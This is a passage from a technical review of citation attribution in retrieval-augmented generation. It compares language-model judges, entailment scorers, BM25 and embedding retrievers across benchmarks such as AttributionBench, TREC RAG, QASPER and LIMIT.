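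| Dataset | Claims scored | Opus 4.8 | Missing scores set to 0.5 | Best automatic scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | 101 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| LFQA | 105 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 100 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| ExpertQA | 102 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

The language model stayed above chance on every dataset, though it was not always the best. No scorer in the first table stayed comfortably above chance throughout, because all of them did poorly on ExpertQA. The samples had only about 50 claims of each label per dataset, so the differences in the first two rows could easily be due to chance. The automatic scorers also ran on the full datasets instead of the samples.

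The saved results don't show whether the model refused, ran out of space or hit a technical error for the missing 15%. If the model tended to skip hard claims, the scores in the third column are too high.

The program cut the evidence to 1,500 characters, or roughly 250 words, which probably put Opus 4.8 at a disadvantage. LFQA's evidence averages 321 words, so the model could not have seen all of it for many of those claims. It also had to answer within 20 tokens, which left no room to write out its reasoning. The result is therefore a poor guide to how well a language model can do with the whole source and room to reason.

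### What a judge costs

Ding and colleagues put the cost of the language model at about 100 times that of the automatic scorers. The difference hardly matters for a single answer, but it does for a search engine that checks millions. Paying more doesn't always produce a better ranking. In the test by Goo and colleagues, AttrScore-3B matched GPT-4o and ran on a single graphics card.

A designer could use both, with a lighter checker first and a language model for the citations it can't settle. Suppose the lighter checker uses 1 unit of compute per citation and the language model uses 100. If the lighter checker settles 80% of citations and passes on the rest, the average is 1 + 0.2 × 100 = 21 units per citation. The saving depends on the lighter checker being right when it is confident, so an entailment model or MiniCheck suits the first pass better than a similarity score, which can be high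 even when the source contradicts the claim.

### AttributionBench's own results

Language models had already produced unimpressive results on the audit's datasets in 2024. Li and colleagues measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. Averaged over the same four datasets, GPT-4 scored 73.3% when it reasoned step by step, an 11-billion-parameter entailment model scored 72.2%, and FLAN-UL2, a general model from Google, scored 73.6%.

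Training on about 13,000 labelled examples helped more than switching to a larger model. FLAN-T5 with 770 million parameters rose from 57.3% to 73.8%, just above GPT-4, and the best trained models reached 78.5%. ExpertQA was again the exception, with no model above 62%.

Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 was also far too lenient, accepting about two-thirds of the unsupported claims in ExpertQA. Li and colleagues tried stricter prompts on GPT-3.5, but these mostly replaced wrong acceptances with wrong rejections, much as moving a threshold would.

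Details accounted for 66% of GPT-3.5's errors. In one, the model accepted evidence that a man "fell out of favor with the regime" as support for the claim that he became a traitor. Other errors involved dates, numbers, names and the links between events, so a language model's mistakes can resemble those of a similarity score.

Another 26.8% arose because the annotators could see the whole web page, while the model got a snippet. This figure includes the ambiguous references discussed earlier and a further 11.2% in which the human label looked wrong.

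At least one of those labels may have been right. The claim is that Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002. According to the evidence, Ireland's next chance to reach the finals is in 2026, 24 years after its last appearance. Li and colleagues say that nobody could conclude from this text that the claim is supported, but 2026 minus 24 is 2002. A reader who knows which finals the passage means can confirm the claim, and the annotator presumably did.

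### Human and language-model judgments at TREC

The largest comparison with human judges comes from TREC, a series of shared evaluations run by the US standards institute NIST. Thakur and colleagues collected about 11,000 human judgments on answers from 45 submissions to the 2024 track. The assessors worked from scratch on 22 topics, but for another 14 they saw GPT-4o's label first and could change it.

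| Label, for the 22 topics judged from scratch | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 2,752 | 3,110 |
| Partial support | 1,652 | 2,421 |
| No support | 2,338 | 1,211 |

People and GPT-4o chose the same label 56% of the time. Random labelling with the same totals would agree about 34% of the time, so the kappa is roughly 0.33. Most of the difference between their totals is in the no-support label, which GPT-4o chose about half as often as people did.

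Agreement rose to 72% when the assessors saw GPT-4o's label. The label may have helped some of them notice something they would have missed, and it may have led others to accept a judgment they would not have made. The figure doesn't distinguish between these effects, so it shouldn't count as evidence that GPT-4o was right.

Another person judged the 537 disputed pairs without relying on either label, and agreed more with GPT-4o (kappa 0.27) than with the first assessor (0.07). Both values are low partly because the sample contained only disputes. Still, the result suggests that a substantial share of GPT-4o's apparent errors were errors by the assessors, who had thousands of long passages to read.

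Disagreements over single citations mattered less when comparing whole systems. The rankings by people and by GPT-4o had a Kendall correlation above 0.79, which means they put about nine in ten pairs of systems in the same order. A language model is therefore more reliable for judging which system cites better than for judging whether a single citation supports its claim.

The next edition of the track made the task harder. It replaced the short search queries with requests of several sentences, and it again checked each answer sentence against its cited document (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*). Sentences that combine several aspects of a subject leave more room for partial support, the label judges disagree on most.

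### How far human labels can serve as the standard

Agreement between models can't replace human labels. Ding and colleagues had Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label the same 160 AttributionBench claims. The two models, from different companies, had a kappa of 0.83 with each other but about 0.47 with the human labels. If half the claims were supported, as in the full collection, a kappa of 0.47 means that the models and the human labels agreed on about 74% of them.

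The two models matched the human label for 93% and 88% of claims on AttributedQA, but for only 58% and 63% on ExpertQA. On Stanford-GenSearch, they agreed with each other almost perfectly but differed from the human labels.

The models may share a mistaken idea of support. Or they may be applying the definition to the text in front of them, while the people had seen more of the page or grown tired. The TREC dispute study supports the second explanation for some cases, and the negation tests show that the first is possible. The numbers alone aren't enough to decide between them, and knowing how often two people agree on the same claims would help.

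Support is defined by what a reader would affirm, so the standard has to come from people. A single label from a hurried annotator is a weak standard. Labels are more useful when annotators see exactly the text that the checker sees, several people judge each item, and someone reviews the cases where people and a strong model disagree. That review should also include a sample of the cases where they agree, or it will miss the errors they share.

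Li and colleagues cite a price of about $15 for 15 labelled examples. At that rate, collecting three labels for each of 200 citations would cost around $600, a small expense for a company choosing a checker to run on every answer it produces.

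## Why embedding retrievers are preferred to word matching, and whether the reasons hold

Ramu and colleagues recommend embedding retrievers over BM25 because of a small result on QASPER, the dataset of questions about research papers. Rewriting the answers as coarse claims lowered BM25's F1 slightly more than GTR's or MonoT5's, and they suspect that the changed wording hurt BM25 because it scores by word frequency. Spelled out, the argument runs:

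1. Generated answers paraphrase their sources.
2. Splitting and rewriting an answer moves its wording further from the source.
3. BM25 can match only words that the claim and the evidence share, so it misses paraphrases.
4. An embedding retriever compares meaning, so it is the safer choice.

BM25's formula prevents it from matching synonyms. The rest of the argument for embedding retrievers depends on how people and models word their answers, and on what these retrievers learn in training.

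### How far answers paraphrase their sources

Buchmann and Gurevych measured how many of an answer's words occur in its evidence and how many occur in the other documents or paragraphs that a retriever could return by mistake.

| Reference answers | Words found in the evidence | Words found in other texts |
|---|---|---|
| RepliQA, facts from one document | 100% | 18% |
| QASPER, copied from the paper | 85% | 14% |
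| QASPER, written freely | 63% | 17% |
| BoolQ-M, yes or no | 3% | 2% |

RepliQA's figure is 100% by design, because the benchmark keeps only questions whose answers occur word for word in the source. QASPER's freely written answers are more informative. They share nearly two-thirds of their words with the evidence and about a sixth with other paragraphs. BM25 can use that difference to find the evidence, but a yes-or-no answer leaves it nothing to match.

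People wrote the QASPER answers, and language models may paraphrase more than people do. But the answers in Verifiability came from generative search engines, and retrievers did well on those too, even after researchers removed every sentence copied exactly from its source. *Post-Hoc Answer Attribution for Grounded and Trustworthy Long Document Comprehension* takes this as a sign that the existing datasets contain less paraphrasing than the task requires. The premise about paraphrasing may hold for other systems, but the data behind the recommendation support it only weakly.

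### What rewriting does to each retriever

Rewriting a claim can bring its wording closer to that of its source. For example, replacing "it" with "the Alden Bridge" adds words that the evidence probably contains. Splitting a sentence, however, leaves each claim with fewer words to match.

On QASPER, rewriting the claims as coarse ones lowered F1 at a cut-off of one sentence by 0.03 for BM25 and by 0.01 for GTR and MonoT5. BM25 went from 0.01 ahead of GTR to 0.01 behind. At a cut-off of two sentences, the two tied at 0.26 after rewriting. Differences this small could be chance, since BM25's precision of 0.42 before rewriting has a standard error of about 0.02 on 599 questions. On Verifiability, the same rewriting slightly raised F1 for both BM25 and GTR.

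The case for embeddings is stronger with atomic facts. On Verifiability, using atomic facts lowered the precision of BM25's top result from 0.66 to 0.31, but GTR's only from 0.66 to 0.57. On QASPER, however, GTR's precision fell nearly as much as BM25's, from 0.41 to 0.28 compared with 0.42 to 0.24.

Some of BM25's loss on Verifiability may still come from the merging step, which compares raw scores across claims. Dividing each score by the highest score for its claim would help test this and take little work.

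### BM25 against GTR and Dragon

The first three rows of the table compare BM25 with GTR, using whole answer sentences as queries. The remaining rows compare BM25 with Dragon, using the question joined to the correct answer as the query.

| Dataset | Measure | BM25 | Embedding retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | F1 at 1 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| QASPER | F1 at 1 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| HAGRID | precision at 1 | 0.815 | 0.899 |
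| RepliQA | recall | 98.5% | 99.4% |
| BoolQ-M | recall | 68.3% | 100% |
| MuSiQue | recall | 48.7% | 70.4% |
| NeoQA | recall | 70.8% | 68.0% |

GTR's lead on HAGRID nearly disappears when each retriever returns two passages, where its precision is 0.744 and BM25's is 0.740. HAGRID has fewer than three passages per question, so a retriever that returns two has few ways to choose wrongly. GTR's lead at one passage still matters to a reader who sees only one citation.

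Dragon's advantage over BM25 on BoolQ-M is hard to explain. The evidence contains 72% of the question's words and the other documents only 27%, so BM25 should be able to separate them. Part of the gap may come from how the software prepares the text. One question in the original BoolQ is "is axl rose the new lead singer of acdc", and a program that keeps capitals and punctuation would not match "axl rose" to "Axl Rose" or "acdc" to "AC/DC".

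MuSiQue shows a weakness of word matching. Its distractors contain 43% of the question's words and its evidence documents contain 36% to 46%, so BM25 can use the rarity of the matching words to tell them apart, but not their number. In NeoQA, evidence contains 65% to 71% of the words in questions that link two facts, compared with 50% for the distractors, and BM25 does slightly better than Dragon. NeoQA's articles are also about three times as long as the documents in the other three datasets, which may hurt Dragon because it must fit each article into one vector.

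Buchmann and Gurevych also tested both retrievers on answers that six language models wrote for QASPER. MiniCheck accepted the evidence from Dragon more often than the evidence from BM25 for all six, by 3.6 to 9.8 points. On summaries of government reports, where each query is a full sentence, BM25 did slightly better. An entailment model accepted 81.6% of Llama 3.1 8B's sentences with BM25's evidence and 80.9% with Dragon's.

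Dragon therefore improves most over BM25 when the answer contributes few useful words, as with a bare "yes" or a two-word name. A full sentence with names and dates usually gives BM25 enough words to match.

### Word overlap and embeddings as judges of support

In their audit, Ding and colleagues compared similarity scores with human support labels. They measured word overlap with Jaccard similarity. Unlike BM25, this score gives a common word like "the" as much weight as a rare name like "Alden", and it falls when the evidence is long because each new word enlarges the combined vocabulary. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about BM25.

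The table gives AUROC. The last column is the audit's fixed blend of word overlap and MiniLM.

| Dataset | Word overlap | MiniLM | MPNet | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | 0.634 | 0.813 | 0.766 | 0.807 |
| LFQA | 0.802 | 0.739 | 0.771 | 0.764 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.818 | 0.800 | 0.779 | 0.828 |
| ExpertQA | 0.539 | 0.608 | 0.618 | 0.603 |
| HAGRID | 0.752 | 0.719 | 0.750 | 0.722 |
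| VitaminC | 0.619 | 0.613 | 0.609 | 0.628 |

Word overlap beats both embedding models on four of the six datasets, though its leads on HAGRID and VitaminC are very small. Embeddings have by far the largest single advantage, on AttributedQA, where the answers are short. Word overlap is ahead on LFQA, where the answers are paragraph-length. The pattern matches the retrieval results.

Both comparisons include HAGRID, but GTR was better at picking a supporting passage for an answer sentence in one, and word overlap was marginally better at telling supported sentences from unsupported ones in the other. The two comparisons also used different embedding models, but a retriever's success at finding evidence is still a poor guide to how well a similarity score will work for judging it.

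Across the 17 datasets with human labels, AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.84 for both word overlap and MiniLM, and from 0.48 to 0.85 for MPNet. Knowing only that a score is "semantic" is therefore little help in predicting how well it will work on a new collection.

### Distractors that share words with the claim

Ding and colleagues also tested scorers on matching sentences from ASQA, a set of long answers to ambiguous questions, to their passages. For each sentence, the scorers ranked the passages for the right question together with five distractors from other questions. MPNet ranked a right passage first 93.4% of the time, compared with 77.5% for word overlap.

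The test used distractors chosen for their high word overlap with the sentence, which puts word matching at a disadvantage. The distractors also came from other questions, so most were probably about other subjects and easy for an embedding model to reject. A contradiction about the same subject would be much harder for it to reject.

On MS MARCO, whether embeddings or word overlap did better depended on the distractors. With word-matched distractors from other questions, embeddings were right 99.5% of the time and word overlap 88.5%. With distractors that a search engine had returned for the same question, word overlap led by 68.3% to 64.6%, counting the passage a person had selected as relevant as the correct one. Word overlap also led by 95.9% to 93.8% on HotpotQA, where the answers are short but reuse names from the question.

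When an attributor searches a single document, the candidate passages are mostly about one subject, so the task is more like the second MS MARCO test than the first. Embeddings have a clearer advantage when the candidates come from a large mixed collection, where a passage can share many words with a claim by chance.

### What embedding retrievers respond to

The last step of the argument assumes that embedding retrievers compare meaning. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, tested this with facts from Wikipedia articles. They turned each fact into a question and built pairs of documents that differed in one respect, with 250 questions for each test. Dragon and several similar models had four consistent preferences:

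- **Literal matches.** If the question used a short form of a name, a document with the same form scored higher than one with a longer form of the same name.
- **Early position.** A document scored higher when the sentence with the answer came first.
- **Brevity.** The answer sentence alone scored higher than the same sentence followed by the rest of its article.
- **Repetition.** Extra sentences that repeated the name in the question raised the score.

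BM25 shares most of these biases. It requires literal matches, rewards repetition and usually favours shorter texts, but it ignores word order and so has no preference for early sentences. The experiment undermines the idea that embedding retrieval does not depend on wording. Embedding retrievers can match a passage that words things differently from the query, but they still favour passages that use the query's own words.

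Fayyaz and colleagues then combined the biases. For the question of who published the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, one document repeated the title twice and added that the game received mixed reviews. The other named Ubisoft as the publisher, but between unrelated sentences about a Nigerian town. Dragon+ scored the document with the answer higher in three of 250 cases (1.2%). ReasonIR-8B, a much larger embedding model, did so in 8.0%.

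BM25 would probably fail this test as well, because the wrong document is short and full of the question's words. The test is also harder than most attribution tasks. A claim such as "Ubisoft published *Assassin's Creed Unity*" contains the answer, which gives both kinds of retriever more to match, and scoring sentences separately removes the padding. The preference for literal matches would remain, and it raises the rank of a sentence like "The Alden Bridge did not open in 1932 as planned".

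### The limit on single vectors

Embedding retrievers also face a mathematical limit. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many numbers a vector needs if, for every possible set of k documents out of n, some query must return exactly that set. They assume that all vectors have length 1 and that every right document scores above every wrong one by at least 2γ. The proof goes as follows:

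1. Take two different sets of k documents. The first contains some document i that the second lacks, and the second contains some document j that the first lacks.
2. The query for the first set must score i above j by 2γ, and the query for the second must do the reverse. This is possible only if the two query vectors are at least 2γ apart.
3. Balls of radius γ around all the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ.
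4. In d dimensions, volume grows with the radius to the power d, so the large ball has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d small ones.

The number of possible sets, written C(n, k), can't exceed that figure, which gives

d ≥ ln C(n, k) ÷ ln(1 + 1/γ)

With γ at 0.1, a retriever needs at least 4,257 numbers per vector to be able to return any set of 1,000 documents out of 10 million, slightly more than the largest embeddings in common research use. But an attributor usually needs a few sentences from one document, and the minimum is then far below the 768 numbers in a GTR vector. It is 4 for any two sentences out of 130, roughly the situation in Verifiability, and 10 for any four out of 517, the average length of a QASPER paper.

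The formula gives only a lower bound on the length of the vectors. For 100 documents the bound was 4 numbers, but when Weller and colleagues dropped the language model and adjusted the vectors directly, they needed more than 18 to return every pair. Extrapolated to vectors of 768 numbers, their results give a limit of about 1.7 million documents, beyond which some pairs can't be returned. That limit may matter for a web search engine, but it is no reason to avoid embeddings when searching a single document.

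### The LIMIT dataset

Weller and colleagues also built a dataset, LIMIT, to show the problem in ordinary language. Each of its 50,000 documents lists things that one person likes, and each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing. Each query has two correct documents. Embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the correct documents into their first 100 results, while BM25 was close to perfect.

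Results on a small version with 46 documents suggest that vector length was not the main cause. Vectors of twelve numbers are enough to represent every pair in it, yet the best embedding model, with far longer vectors, found less than 60% of the right documents in its first two results. Training on similar examples barely helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all the documents and queries in one prompt, answered every query correctly.

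Later work also suggests causes other than geometry. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) reports that independent studies attributed LIMIT's difficulty to other factors, including failures of learning. It also finds that on realistic benchmarks, too, embedding retrievers often do far worse than their document vectors would allow. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) proves that the dimension the best possible embeddings need grows only logarithmically with the amount of data.

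Still, some collections are truly hard to search with one vector per text. Garg and Shiragur (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, construct queries and documents for which single-vector embeddings must be exponentially large, while embeddings with several vectors per text need only polynomial size. On a benchmark based on this construction, further training barely improved single-vector models but substantially improved multi-vector ones.

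Each document in LIMIT lists dozens of things a person likes, and a single vector represents it poorly when the query concerns only one of them. A long source passage with many facts has the same problem, so an embedding retriever used for attribution should do better if the program splits the source into sentences first.

LIMIT also contains the clearest evidence in favour of embeddings. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small version's documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89%, to below those of most embedding models, while the score of Qwen3's embedding model fell by 38.9%. BM25 therefore fails badly when a source uses different words from the answer.

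### When similarity ranks expert citations low

Closeness in meaning was a poor guide to which paragraphs experts cited in one test on legal sources. In *Re-Ranking Through an Attribution Lens for Citation Quality in Legal QA*, Elganayni and Saleh used a large version of GTR to retrieve 50 paragraphs of human rights judgments for each of 1,116 questions. The paragraphs that experts had cited had an average rank of 37.4, worse than the 25.5 expected if the 50 were in random order.

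For a question about disclosure under Article 6 (the right to a fair trial), eight of the first ten paragraphs GTR retrieved were about the media and Article 10 (freedom of expression). Elganayni and Saleh attribute this to shared keywords, although GTR was supposed to reduce such errors.

The result shows that similarity can stop being useful once every candidate is on topic, as candidates usually are within a single document. It is not evidence for BM25, which was not tested and might have made the same error. The comparison also used the question as the query, whereas an attributor would search with a claim from the answer.

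A cross-encoder trained on ordinary relevance labels raised the share of Mistral 7B's cited sentences that had support from 74.8% to 76.4%. Training the same cross-encoder to predict each paragraph's influence on the answer raised the share to 79.8%.

### Combining words and embeddings

Since BM25 and embeddings fail on different claims, a designer may want to use both. In the audit by Ding and colleagues, a blend of the two beat either method alone on Stanford-GenSearch, VitaminC, MS MARCO and HotpotQA, and fell between them on the other datasets in the main comparison. On AttributedQA, where word overlap did poorly, the blend scored only 0.006 below MiniLM alone. Blending mostly protects against choosing the worse method, since its largest gain over the better one was about four points, on the MS MARCO ranking test. In the ASQA test with word-matched distractors, any substantial weight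 on word overlap made the results worse.

A blend can't correct an error that both parts make. In the bridge example, the contradiction has a word overlap of 0.45 with the claim, and the paraphrase has 0.30. The audit weights word overlap at 0.47 and the cosine at 0.53, so the paraphrase would rank higher only if its cosine were at least 0.14 above the contradiction's. An embedding model that places both sentences near other texts about the bridge's opening is unlikely to produce such a gap.

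BM25 is harder to combine with cosine similarity than Jaccard similarity is, because BM25 scores have no fixed maximum and could outweigh the cosine. A designer can rescale the BM25 scores for each claim or combine the two rankings instead of the scores.

Learned weights don't guarantee an improvement either. Buchmann and Gurevych used them to combine the scores of BM25 and Dragon with the language model's own citations. On NeoQA with Qwen3-32B, the combination reached a recall of 90.8%, compared with 81.4% for the model alone and no more than 72% for either retriever. On QASPER with Llama 3.3 70B, MiniCheck accepted 61.5% of answers with BM25's evidence and 65.1% with Dragon's, but 57.2% with the combination. The model's own citations did worst, at 46.7%, and the learned weights evidently gave them too much influence.

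A safer design takes the ten best sentences from BM25 and the ten best from an embedding retriever, then gives the combined shortlist of at most 20 sentences to a cross-encoder or a language model, which reads them together with the claim. The two retrievers' scores don't have to share a scale, and a paraphrase that BM25 ranks low can still reach the shortlist through the embedding retriever.

### Choosing a retriever

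BM25 is a reasonable choice for tracing full answer sentences to one document, especially when the sentences contain names, dates or numbers. It needs no graphics card, and a developer can see which words produced a score. It also suits documents that users upload once, because it doesn't require computing vectors.

Embeddings make more sense than word matching when answers are very short, when sources use different vocabulary from the answer, or when a large collection will be searched for many claims. A health site that explains medical papers in everyday language has good reason to use them, since "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" share no words.

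Neither embedding retrievers nor word matching is the obvious choice when a program has enough compute to process each claim together with each sentence. MonoT5 had a higher F1 at one sentence than both BM25 and GTR for whole answer sentences on Verifiability, QASPER and HAGRID. Ramu and colleagues count this result in favour of embedding retrievers, but MonoT5 is a cross-encoder, which processes the claim and sentence together instead of embedding them separately.

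A small test can settle the choice for a particular system. Someone marks the evidence for 100 claims, and the program counts how often BM25 includes it in a shortlist of 20. If BM25 misses the evidence for three claims, switching to embeddings can fix at most those three, and may miss evidence that BM25 found. If BM25 misses 30, the paraphrase argument probably applies, and reading the missed cases will show whether different wording caused them.
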